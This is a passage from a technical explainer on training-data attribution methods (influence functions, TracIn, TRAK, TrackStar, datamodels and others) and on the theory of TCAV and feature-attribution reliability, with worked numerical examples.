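The usual remedy for downward curvature is damping, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for a small network that had not finished training. Damping barely affects directions with strong curvature but has a large effect in flat ones. For example, dividing a gradient by a curvature of 0.001 multiplies it by 1,000, but damping of 0.01 reduces that factor to about 91.

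Researchers often also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters. This matrix never has negative curvature for standard losses such as cross-entropy.

These repairs change what the score estimates. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) explains that the repaired formula approximates a smaller change than retraining from scratch. This change starts from the trained network and alters the weight of $z$, with penalties for changing the network's outputs on the training data and for moving its parameters. The result is called the proximal Bregman response function. The paper's tests compare the scores with this quantity and leave open how well it matches the effects of real training.

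To make the matrix small enough to invert, they use Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC). Consider a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. It has a million weights, so its part of the Gauss-Newton matrix has a trillion entries. But the gradient for those weights has a simple structure. The entry for the weight from input $i$ to output $j$ is the activation at input $i$ multiplied by the gradient at output $j$. K-FAC assumes that the activations are statistically independent of the gradients at the outputs, and that different layers are independent of each other. The layer's trillion entries then follow from two tables, $A$ for the activations and $S$ for the output gradients, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns:

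$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S$$

The Kronecker product $A \otimes S$ multiplies every entry of $A$ by every entry of $S$. Its inverse is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$, so the computer inverts two matrices with a million entries each instead of one with a trillion.

Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one in another pass through the training data, instead of deriving it from the two tables. The correction seems to matter little for the final ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.97 between rankings with and without it, on a small set of test sentences.

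Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, though only to one type of layer. They still needed a gradient for every candidate text, so they processed dozens of queries together and compressed the query gradients to fit them in memory. In some searches they also kept only candidates that shared words with the query, which excludes influential texts that use different words. Such shortcuts can affect the results. In Sindlinger and colleagues' comparison, rankings from their version of the batching method correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75 with rankings from other ways of applying the same matrix.

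### Multiplying gradients directly

Dropping the Hessian takes the least computation and amounts to assuming that the loss curves equally in all directions. The score is then the inner product of the training and test gradients at the final parameters. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) calls this score GradDot. It needs only the final parameters and estimates how much one more training step on $z$ would lower the test loss.

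*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which applies the same idea to the whole of training. Each training step on $z$ slightly raises or lowers the test loss, and the ideal TracIn score for $z$ is the net reduction over all the steps that used it.

To illustrate this with the three data points, suppose training starts at $\theta = 0$ and takes one step on each of 1, 2 and 6, in that order, with a learning rate of 0.5. The test loss starts at 2.

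| Step on | θ moves | Test loss moves | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 2 to 1.125 | +0.875 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1.25 | 1.125 to 0.281 | +0.844 |
| 6 | 1.25 to 3.625 | 0.281 to 1.320 | −1.039 |

The credits add up to 0.68, the total fall in test loss. Garima and colleagues prove that this holds for any training run with one example per step. But the credits depend on the order of the training examples. If 6 comes first, it moves $\theta$ from 0 to 3 and gets a credit of +1.5, although it is the harmful point in the leave-one-out ranking. For the same reason, two identical training examples will almost always get different scores, as the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out.

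Measuring the test loss after every step would require choosing the test example before training. Garima and colleagues therefore estimate each reduction from gradients, and they compute the gradients only at checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved during training:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z, \theta_i) \cdot \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_i)$$

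Here $\theta_i$ is the $i$-th checkpoint and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at that checkpoint. This version gives identical examples identical scores. It assumes small steps, because the gradient gives only the slope at the current parameters. In the table, the step on 6 is so large that the gradient estimate is +1.78 instead of −1.04. Real learning rates are usually much smaller, and on handwritten digits Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual changes per step.

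The choice of checkpoints also matters, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only some of them can make the estimates less accurate. On the digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full sum better than the final checkpoint did, because by the end the loss has flattened and the gradients are small. GradDot uses these small final gradients when it is applied to a finished model.

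### Large and small gradients

Products of gradients favour training examples with large gradients, which are often outliers or wrongly labelled. The same few examples can then appear at the top of the list for many unrelated test examples. A common fix is to scale every gradient to length 1, so that the score depends only on direction, but this discards information about how much an example moves the parameters. In the three-point example, where a gradient's direction is its sign, the points 1 and 2 would tie.

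Small gradients cause the opposite problem. For the usual classification loss, the gradient on an example is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this shrinks the scores of the examples a model has learned best almost to zero. If the bone-age network gives the correct label of a tagged training X-ray a probability of 99 percent, the factor is 0.01, so the X-ray may rank low even if it helped teach the network the shortcut. Yu and colleagues replace the loss with the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, whose gradient points in the same direction but lacks the factor $1 - p$.

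### Compressing gradients

Even without a Hessian, each gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters. For a large model, storing a gradient for every training example is impractical, and recomputing them all for each new test example is slow. Random projection shortens each gradient by replacing its entries with a smaller number of randomly weighted sums of them. The inner products of the shortened gradients match those of the originals on average, so the analyst can compute each training gradient once, store the short version, and reuse it for any test example.

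TRAK, from Park and colleagues, ranks training points by adapting the influence formula for logistic regression, a simple classifier for which influence estimates work well. Near the trained parameters, a network's output is roughly a linear function of its parameters, and the gradient of the output gives the coefficients. TRAK therefore treats the network as a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients instead of pixels. It shortens the gradients by random projection, builds a small substitute for the Hessian from their products with one another, and applies the formula. Because two training runs on the same data can produce different networks, it combines the results from several trained networks. The score estimates how leaving out a training example would change the network's output, not its loss.

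*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, a method built for a language model with 8 billion parameters and a training set of 365 million passages. For each passage, TrackStar computes the gradient of the loss and divides every entry by that parameter's typical gradient size, which the training software had already recorded. Without this step, a few parameters with huge gradients would dominate the score. TrackStar then shortens the gradient to 65,536 numbers, applies a substitute for the Hessian, and scales the result to length 1. The score is the inner product of two such vectors.

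Chang and colleagues found that this alone tended to retrieve passages worded like the question. In a set of questions such as "Carleton College is located in the following country", most of each gradient reflects the template. They therefore built the Hessian substitute mostly from the gradients of the test questions, with a weight of 0.90 or 0.99 depending on the dataset, and the rest from the training data. This suppresses what the questions have in common, but it also makes a passage's score for one question depend on the other questions in the test set. After these changes, the size of the score no longer predicts a change in the loss, so the score is useful only for ranking.

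### Following the training run

Another family of methods returns to the training run and works out how a small change at one step would have carried through to the end. This removes the need for training to have reached a minimum. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, analyse the basic version, SGD-influence, which Hara and colleagues proposed in 2019. If $z$ had been missing from step $s$ of a run that ended with parameters $\theta_T$, the change in the final test loss would be about:

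$$\eta_s\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\right] \nabla L(z, \theta_s)$$

The right-hand gradient and the learning rate give the immediate shift in the parameters. Each factor in the product describes how a later step shrinks or stretches that shift. The left-hand gradient converts the resulting shift into a change in the test loss.

In the run that visited 1, 2 and 6, skipping the first step would have left $\theta$ at 0 instead of 0.5. Each later step halves this difference, so $\theta$ would have ended at 3.5 instead of 3.625, and the test loss would have been 0.195 lower. The SGD-influence formula gives 0.203, which makes the point 1 slightly harmful, even though TracIn gave it a credit of +0.875. Both figures are correct, because TracIn measures the effect of each step when it is taken, while SGD-influence estimates the effect that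 remains at the end of training. The first step moved $\theta$ towards 2, but the step on 6 later moved it past 2, so what remained of the first step's upward push increased the final loss.

These methods need a detailed log of training, including the learning rate and the examples used at each step, as well as the right update rule. Engineers now train most networks with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter using running averages of past gradients. The formula above doesn't account for how leaving out an example changes those averages and therefore many later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a version that tracks both the averages and the parameters, and it matched retraining more closely in all their tests.

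SOURCE, published by Bae and colleagues in 2024, reduces the computation required by dividing the training run into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature as stable within each one, so it needs only a few checkpoints. MAGIC, published by Ilyas and Engstrom in 2025, uses more computation to calculate the derivative exactly, by backpropagating through the entire training process. Both are designed to predict the effect of retraining more accurately than influence functions can. Sindlinger and colleagues left both methods out of their comparison because they scale poorly to large numbers of test examples.

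### Fitting a model to many retrained networks

Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, use no gradients of the network at all. The analyst trains many networks, each on a random subset of the training data, and records the output of each one for the same test example. A linear regression then predicts the output from the list of examples in the subset:

$$\min_\beta\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \Big(\beta^\top \mathbf{1}_{S_j} - f_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1$$

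Here $f_j$ is the output of the network trained on subset $S_j$, and $\mathbf{1}_{S_j}$ has a 1 for each training example in the subset and a 0 for each one left out. The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the score of training example $i$, and the last term sets most of these coefficients to zero.

With three data points, the analyst can use every subset of size two. The test losses after training on {1, 2}, {1, 6} and {2, 6} are 0.125, 1.125 and 2. Without the penalty, coefficients of −0.375 for 1, 0.5 for 2 and 1.5 for 6 reproduce these losses exactly. A high coefficient means that including the point raises the test loss, so the order from helpful to harmful is again 1, 2, 6.

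A datamodel measures the average effect of including an example when a good part of the data is missing, which can differ from the leave-one-out effect. Suppose a network can learn something from either of two identical X-rays. Each then has a leave-one-out effect of zero. But a random half of the data will often contain neither, and adding one then makes a difference, so the datamodel gives both credit. Datamodels still wouldn't help the engineer looking for the hospital tag, because a random half of the data would contain many of the several hundred tagged X-rays. TracIn is less affected by redundant examples because it gives credit to every training step that lowered the test loss, however many similar steps there were.

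Park and colleagues estimate that accurate datamodel coefficients may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs, and they regard datamodels as an ideal for less compute-intensive methods to imitate.

### Cheaper rivals

Representer points, a method that Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2018, explain a class score using only the network's final layer. If training penalises large weights and the final layer has reached a point where its gradient is zero, its weights are a weighted sum of the activations of the training examples. The score for class $c$ then splits exactly into one term per training example:

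$$S_c(x_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{i}\, \big(a_i \cdot a_{\text{test}}\big)$$

The activations $a$ are the inputs to the final layer. The coefficient $\alpha_i$ is positive for training examples of class $c$ and negative for the rest, and it is larger in magnitude when the network fits the example badly. The method needs only the final weights and the training data, though Garima and colleagues had to retrain the final layer to get its gradient to zero.

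The sum is exact, but it shows how the score breaks down, not what would happen if the model were trained without a given example. It can also miss harmful examples. Activations that come straight from a ReLU are never negative, so their inner products are never negative either, and every training image of a class counts in favour of that class. Koh and Liang's classifier of 1s and 7s was a logistic regression on pixel values, which are also never negative, so even the training 7s that made it less sure of another 7 would appear helpful.

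An even simpler approach is to rank training examples by their similarity to the test example, for instance by comparing their activations. For text, BM25 ranks passages by how many of the query's words they contain, giving more weight to rare words. It doesn't use the model, so it would return the same list for a model trained on entirely different data, and that list can't explain a model's behaviour. In Chang and colleagues' tests, BM25 was nevertheless better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated a fact, although the passages TrackStar found had more effect on the model's predictions.

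The influence formula stays the same if the training and test examples swap places, so one can also estimate influence by training briefly on the test example and checking which training examples are affected. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) takes ten steps that make a generated text more likely and, from the same starting point, ten that make it less likely. It then ranks the training passages by the absolute difference in their loss between the two resulting models, so the list mixes helpful and harmful passages. The method needs only the final weights and avoids computing a gradient for each training passage at query time.

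The methods need different materials and estimate different quantities, so two rankings of the same data can disagree without either containing a mistake.

| Method | What it needs | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Final weights, training data | Change in test loss if one example were missing |
| Damped K-FAC, EK-FAC | Final weights, training data | The same, with penalties for changing outputs and parameters |
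| GradDot | Final weights, training data | Fall in test loss from one more step on the example |
| TracIn | Checkpoints, learning rates | Total fall in test loss on steps that used the example |
| TRAK | Final weights of several trained networks | Change in output if one example were missing, for a linear approximation |
| TrackStar | Final weights, typical gradient sizes, a set of test questions | Similarity of corrected gradients, for ranking only |
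| SGD-influence, MAGIC | Full training recipe and log | Change in the result of one particular run |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints, learning rates | Approximate effect of leaving out the example during training |
| Datamodels | Full training recipe, thousands of retrainings | Average effect of including the example in a random subset |
| Representer points | Final weights, with the last layer retrained | The example's share of a class score |
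| Backward method | Final weights, training data | Change in the example's loss after training on the output |
| Activation similarity | Final weights, training data | Resemblance as the network encodes it |
| BM25 | Training text only | Shared words |

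## What can be proved about the scores

A TCAV score depends on which random photographs the analyst happened to draw. Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how quickly this dependence fades as she adds more. They hold the concept photographs fixed, let the number of random photographs, $N$, grow without limit, and train the classifier by logistic regression. Under their assumptions, the resulting CAV, $\beta_N$, settles towards a fixed vector $\beta_\infty$, and the remaining scatter follows a normal distribution:

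$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

The variance of the CAV, which they measure as the sum of the variances of its entries, therefore falls as $1/N$. Using ten times as many random photographs cuts the variance to a tenth. They prove similar results for the SVM and the difference of means, and find roughly the same rate in experiments on images, text, tables and vision-language models.

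Most of their assumptions are mild. For instance, the random photographs must surround the average concept photograph in activation space, and extreme activations must be rare. The central assumption is that the CAV converges, which they test by experiment but do not prove.

For the difference of means, the variance takes one line. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat the concept photographs as a random draw too, and get:

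$$\text{Cov}(v_{\text{pattern}}) = \frac{\Sigma_{\text{concept}}}{n_{\text{concept}}} + \frac{\Sigma_{\text{random}}}{n_{\text{random}}}$$

Here each $\Sigma$ on the right is the covariance of the activations within one set. Suppose both sets vary equally and the analyst has 60 photographs of each kind. Raising the number of random photographs from 60 to 6,000 only about halves the variance, because the 60 striped photographs contribute as much as before. Adding more random photographs can't bring the variance below that contribution. Wenkmann and Garreau's result has no such limit because they treat the striped photographs as fixed. An analyst who could just as well have picked 60 other pictures of stripes should expect the limit to apply.

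Neither result shows that the CAV converges to the right direction. In the earlier example with the brightness neuron, more photographs would only bring the classifier's CAV closer to (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from the concept's direction.

### Why the score can stay noisy

Concept sensitivity is a linear function of the CAV, so its variance also falls as $1/N$. The TCAV score is the fraction of images with positive sensitivity, so a small change in the CAV's direction can still change the score a lot. In the five-zebra example, changing the CAV from (2, 1) to (1.9, 1.1) makes image E's sensitivity negative and lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.6.

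How often this happens depends on the size of the true sensitivity, $\mu$, compared with the noise. If the estimated sensitivity has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, it is positive with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. For an image with $\mu = 0.1\sigma$, the sign is wrong 16 percent of the time with 100 photographs and 2 percent of the time with 400. If $\mu = 0.01\sigma$, reaching 2 percent takes 40,000 photographs. If $\mu = 0$, the estimate is equally likely to be positive or negative for any $N$.

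Averaging over a class doesn't necessarily cancel these flips, because all the images share one CAV. If 40 of 200 zebra images are neutral and have similar gradients, they flip together and the score changes by 0.2. At the layer just before the class scores, where every image has the same gradient, a neutral concept gets a score of 0 or 1 at random.

On ResNet50, Wenkmann and Garreau saw the variance of the TCAV score for stripes, zigzags and dots fall at first and then level off. They suggest, without proving it, that borderline images, whose sensitivity is close to 0, cause this. In theory, only images with a sensitivity of exactly 0 keep flipping between positive and negative however many examples are added. But their main experiments used at most 300 random photographs, and at that size a tiny sensitivity behaves like zero. The variance doesn't always level off. In the bird experiments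 of the α-TCAV paper, Schnoor and colleagues found that the variance of the class score fell with more examples for every method they tried, including the original count, though generally more slowly than $1/N$.

Wenkmann and Garreau advise analysts who want a stable CAV, perhaps to repair a network, to put all their random photographs into one large set and take the difference of means. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the photographs among several runs and averaging the scores, as Kim and colleagues did. The variance of that average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

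### Replacing the count

Schnoor and colleagues dispute the advice to divide the photographs. Their α-TCAV replaces each yes-or-no vote with a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{TCAV}_\alpha = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x \in X_k} \Phi\big(\alpha\, S(x)\big)$$

A strongly positive sensitivity still counts as nearly 1 and a strongly negative one as nearly 0, but a sensitivity close to zero counts as about one half. With $\alpha = 1$, the zebras give:

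| Zebra image | Sensitivity, CAV (2, 1) | Φ(S) | Sensitivity, CAV (1.9, 1.1) | Φ(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.977 | 1.9 | 0.971 |
| B | 2 | 0.977 | 2.05 | 0.980 |
| C | 1 | 0.841 | 0.8 | 0.788 |
| D | −1 | 0.159 | −0.8 | 0.212 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.540 | −0.04 | 0.484 |
| Average | | 0.699 | | 0.687 |

The turn of the CAV that lowered the count by 0.2 lowers the smooth score by 0.012.

The parameter $\alpha$ sets how sharply a vote moves from 0 to 1. If it is very small, every vote is close to one half, and if it is very large, the smooth score becomes the original count. To choose $\alpha$, Schnoor and colleagues assume that an image's estimated sensitivity has a normal distribution around its true value. The standard error, $\tau$, follows from the CAV's covariance and the image's gradient, so it differs between images. The vote is then $\Phi(\kappa S/\tau)$, and they single out two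 values of $\kappa$.

With $\kappa = 1$, an image's vote is the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, assuming no prior view of its value. Suppose image E has an estimated sensitivity of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.2. Its vote is $\Phi(0.5)$, or 0.69. If more photographs cut the standard error to 0.05 without changing the estimate, the vote rises to 0.98.

With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the smooth score has the same expected value as the average of $s$ separate runs. For five runs, $\kappa$ is 0.5 and image E's vote is 0.60.

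They use this match to argue against splitting the examples. A CAV from a fifth of the photographs has five times the variance, so its votes are wrong more often. If image E's true sensitivity is 0.1, a single CAV from all the photographs gives it a positive vote 69 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for each of the five smaller CAVs. Averaging the five reduces scatter, but the average is still around 0.59, which makes the concept look more neutral than it is. The smooth score with $\kappa = 0.5$ also averages 0.59, but it needs only one CAV and varies less.

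The proof uses the fact that the smooth score equals the five-run score averaged over all the ways the five CAVs could have scattered around their common mean. Averaging out that scatter can only lower the variance. This holds for a whole class, even though its images share a CAV, and for a neutral image the variance falls by about a third. However, the proof requires normally distributed CAVs and their true covariance, so the guarantee is no longer exact when the covariance has to be estimated.

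The disagreement with Wenkmann and Garreau is therefore fairly narrow. Both papers find that averaging several counts is steadier than a single count, and Schnoor and colleagues add that smoothing gives the same average with less noise. But smoothing doesn't make the noise disappear as examples accumulate. For an image with a true sensitivity of exactly 0, their formulas give these variances, whatever the number of photographs:

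| Vote | Variance for a neutral image |
|---|---|
| Count, one CAV | 0.25 |
| Count, averaged over five CAVs | 0.05 |
| Smooth, κ = 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Smooth, κ = 1 | 0.08 |

With $\kappa = 1$, the vote for such an image is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. More photographs shrink the sensitivity and its standard error together, so their ratio does not converge. If $\alpha$ were held fixed, the vote would approach one half, but the score would lose its meaning as a probability. Tiny effects can also still look large with $\kappa = 1$, as they could before. With enough photographs, an image with a true sensitivity of 0.001 gets a vote close to 1.

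Schnoor and colleagues tested the scores on bird photographs, using ten attributes, ten species and between 40 and 400 examples. They redrew the examples 250 times in each setting. The smooth score matched to five runs varied least, and the single count varied most. The ranking of concepts barely changed, so an analyst who only wants to know which attribute matters most gains little from smoothing.

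They had no true sensitivities to compare with, so they computed reference CAVs from separate examples in two ways. One pooled all the birds, and the other compared birds with and without the attribute within each species, so that an attribute common in one species would not bring in that species' other features. The two references sometimes differed considerably in how many images had positive sensitivity. The error of some smooth scores, measured against the within-species reference, rose slightly with more examples because there was less noise to hide the difference between the two directions.

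### What the influence formula estimates

The influence formula is exact for a very small change in the weight of a training example if the training loss has a single minimum, the loss curves upwards in every direction there, and training has reached that minimum. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights can meet these conditions, but deep networks usually don't. They often have more parameters than training examples, so many settings fit the data equally well, and engineers usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero. The loss can then be flat or curve downwards in some directions. Grosse and colleagues point out that when it is flat, the parameters may have no unique response to a change in the data. Even when the conditions hold, the formula only approximates the effect of deleting an example, because deletion is a finite change in weight, although a small one in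 a large dataset.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the difference between the influence function formula and leave-one-out retraining into five terms.

| Term | Where the mismatch comes from |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from random parameters, while the formula starts from the trained ones |
| Proximity gap | Damping penalises moving away from the trained parameters |
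| Non-convergence gap | Training stopped before the minimum, so further training would move the parameters anyway |
| Linearization error | The formula extends a straight line from the trained parameters |
| Solver error | Software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian |

The warm-start gap can hide an example's whole effect. For example, a model might have two parameters that start at (0, 0) and two training examples, A and B. The loss on A depends only on the first parameter and is zero when that parameter is 1. The loss on B depends only on the second parameter and is zero when that parameter is 1. Training on both examples ends at (1, 1). Deleting B and continuing training leaves the parameters at (1, 1), because A already has zero loss, whereas retraining from (0, 0) without B ends at (1, 0). The formula matches the result of continued training. It gives B a score of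 zero because B's gradient at (1, 1) is zero, although B alone determined the second parameter.

When the original model was not trained to convergence, retraining can be the misleading measure of a point's effect, rather than the influence function. For the training data 1, 2 and 6, the minimum is at $\theta = 3$, but suppose training stopped at 2. Deleting the point 1 and training to the end moves $\theta$ from 2 to 4. Half of that shift is unrelated to the deletion, because further training on all three points would have moved $\theta$ to 3. Bae and colleagues regard this part as a nuisance, and argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining to the extent that they leave it out.

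They call the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence terms gaps, not errors, because these come from asking different questions. In their experiments, the gaps caused most of the mismatch, and the two errors were at least ten times smaller for most networks. They conclude that the formula, with damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix, gives a fairly accurate answer to a question that most users didn't mean to ask. That answer is the proximal Bregman response, the parameters that minimise:

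$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta, \hat\theta) \;-\; \frac{1}{n} L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \hat\theta \rVert^2$$

The term $D_i$, a Bregman divergence, penalises moving the output for training example $i$ away from the trained network's output. For squared loss, it is half the squared distance between the two outputs. The middle term rewards a worse fit to $z$, and the last term is the damping penalty. Both penalties are zero at the current parameters $\hat\theta$, so without the middle term the minimum is there, whether or not training had finished. The formula therefore no longer requires the network to have converged. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), the damped Gauss-Newton formula is the exact influence for this different problem, not an approximation.

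"Exact" refers to the rate at which the minimum starts to move, so deleting an example completely still leaves a linearization error. This error can be small, as the three data points show. Suppose training reached 3, the damping is 1, and the analyst deletes the point 1. The damped formula gives 3.33, which is close to the proximal Bregman response of 3.4 but misses most of the shift to $\theta = 4$ that retraining produces.

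Bae and colleagues argue that the response still serves many of the purposes people had in mind, such as finding influential or mislabelled examples. It is less useful to the engineer with the hospital tag, who wants to know what the network would have learned if it had been trained from the start without the tagged X-rays. The response describes a network adjusted to fit one tagged X-ray worse while keeping its outputs on all the training X-rays, including the hundreds of others with tags, close to what they were.

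In 2023, Schioppa and colleagues examined five problematic assumptions behind influence functions and concluded that most can be addressed, but not the assumption that the parameters stay close together. Even without randomness in training, the parameters of two runs that differ in one example move further apart as training continues, so the influence formula becomes less and less predictive. They found influence functions more useful for small parameter changes, where a few further training steps on influential examples could correct a wrong prediction.

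Most training involves randomness, in the starting parameters and in the order of the examples, so even the leave-one-out effect varies between runs. Suppose the loss on a test X-ray has a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs, and deleting one training X-ray raises the average loss by 0.001. The change in loss after a single retraining would then be almost entirely due to chance. Even with 5,000 runs that include the training X-ray and 5,000 that don't, the standard error of the difference would be 0.001, as large as the effect itself.

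Mlodozeniec and colleagues responded to this in 2025 with distributional attribution, which measures how the whole distribution of outputs over possible training runs depends on the data. An example can then matter because it makes the output more variable, even if the average stays the same. They also showed, without assuming a convex loss, that influence functions are in this setting a limit of the methods that follow training step by step. This gives the formula a justification for deep networks that the original derivation can't provide, but the justification applies to the distribution of runs and not to the particular network the engineer received.

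### When a heatmap is no better than guessing

The theorems about pixel attribution are more negative. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers someone who has only the attribution and wants to know how a network's output would change if one feature, such as a pixel, changed a little. For example, she might want to know whether the output would change at all, or whether it would rise or fall.

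Their theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. In a complete method, the credits sum to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, or the average output over several baselines. In a linear method, if the output is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, a feature's credit depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many subsets of the other features.

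Two conditions must hold. The baseline must, at least some of the time, lie outside the range of small changes the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the image with simple bends further away, as ReLU networks of moderate size can.

The theorem concerns a choice between two hypotheses, that there is an effect or that there is none. Sensitivity is the rate at which a person detects an effect when there is one, and specificity is the rate at which they correctly find none. Guessing without looking at the network always gives a total of 1. For example, flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always answering "yes" gives 1 and 0. The theorem shows that no rule based only on the attribution can guarantee a higher total across all the possible models.

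Three networks with a single input show why. All three output 0 at the baseline, 0, and 1 at the actual input, 2. Around 2, one is flat, one is rising and one is falling. By completeness, the credit is 1 in all three, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Linearity extends the argument to images, because the same three functions could describe one pixel's effect in a network that ignores all the others.

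The zero gradient of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$ is the right answer if the question is whether a small change in the input would matter. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient does settle this question if the change is small enough. This reverses the earlier comparison, where the zero looked like a failure and the integrated-gradients credit of 1 looked like the remedy. Integrated gradients is suited to a different question, because when the output is a sum of separate functions, a feature's credit is exactly the change in output from moving that feature to its baseline value.

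The theorem concerns the worst possible model, but Bilodeau and colleagues also studied simple functions and networks produced by ordinary training. For $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, they show that, for a range of baselines, the sign of any complete and linear attribution at $x = 1$ disagrees with the slope between 25 and 50 percent of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared attributions with what the networks did when a feature changed by up to 10 percent of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model around the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

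The image result is weaker evidence against heatmaps than it seems, because each test changed a single pixel, while people who look at a heatmap of the hospital tag care about the whole patch of letters. The theorem, however, extends to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds an impossibility result for much simpler functions, where a single group of correlated features is enough to make scores for individual features fail. It also gives a positive result for scores assigned to groups.

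Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the network directly. If its output can't change faster than a known rate $L$, and an effect of size $\epsilon$ would count as a real one, then testing $n$ random changes of up to $\delta$ in a feature never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs of the network are enough for 92 percent. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and the estimate for a ten-pixel watermark is about 20,000. An engineer who already suspects the tag can do better by erasing it.

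### Can the argument carry over?

The theorem doesn't cover concept sensitivity, which has no baseline and isn't claimed to be complete. The positive result does apply, because concept sensitivity is a gradient along a chosen direction. It shows whether the class score responds to a small enough move along the CAV. It can't show what a larger move would do, for the same reason that a pixel gradient can't.

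Correlated concepts limit what any CAV can show. If every striped photograph also shows grass and no random one does, "striped" and "on grass" produce the same two sets of activations. No method that uses only those sets can determine which concept its direction represents.

The two-parameter model also gives an impossibility result for training-point ranking. Starting from (0, 0), training on A and B ends at (1, 1), and leaving out B changes the second parameter from 1 to 0. Starting from (0, 1), training on both also ends at (1, 1), but leaving out B changes nothing. A method that uses only the final weights and the training data gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. This applies to influence functions, EK-FAC and GradDot, but not to methods that follow the training run.

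All these arguments compare models that someone could construct, and they don't show how often ordinary training produces such models. A proof can show that borderline images make the TCAV score unstable, but not how many zebra images are borderline in ResNet50. Two networks with the same heatmap can be proved capable of behaving in opposite ways near an X-ray, but the proof doesn't show whether two bone-age networks trained on the same data ever would. The impossibility result for training points assumes that B has no loss left and that nothing else in the data affects the second parameter. In a real dataset, many other examples usually affect the same parameters, and only retraining can show how much the starting point still matters.

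## Retraining tests of training-point rankings

An analyst can test a training-point ranking by deleting certain examples, retraining the network, and checking whether the output changes as the ranking predicts. The other two kinds of explanation have no equally clean test. Deleting the pixels that a heatmap highlights produces an image unlike anything in the training data, as Sundararajan and colleagues objected, and pushing activations along a CAV can take them outside the range that real images produce. Removing one X-ray from a training set, by contrast, still leaves an ordinary training set that produces an ordinary network.

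Retraining takes a lot of computation, so researchers mostly test small models or the fine-tuning of larger ones. The results depend on which examples the researchers delete and how well they separate the effect of a deletion from chance.

### Three measures

Leave-one-out correlation is the most direct measure. The analyst picks a test example, retrains the model without each of several training examples in turn, and correlates the actual changes in the loss on the test example with the predicted ones. Most studies use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

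For the three data points 1, 2 and 6, the influence formula gave the wrong size for every point but the right order, so Spearman's correlation is 1. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the pairs of numbers follow a straight line, is 0.96.

With deep networks, chance differences between training runs limit how high the correlation can go. Suppose the true effects of deleting single X-rays have a standard deviation of $s$, the test loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the analyst averages $r$ retrainings per deletion. Even perfect predictions would then reach a Pearson correlation of only about:

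$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2/r}}$$

With $s = 0.001$, $\sigma = 0.05$ and one retraining per X-ray, the ceiling is 0.02. Raising it to 0.9 would take more than 10,000 retrainings per X-ray.

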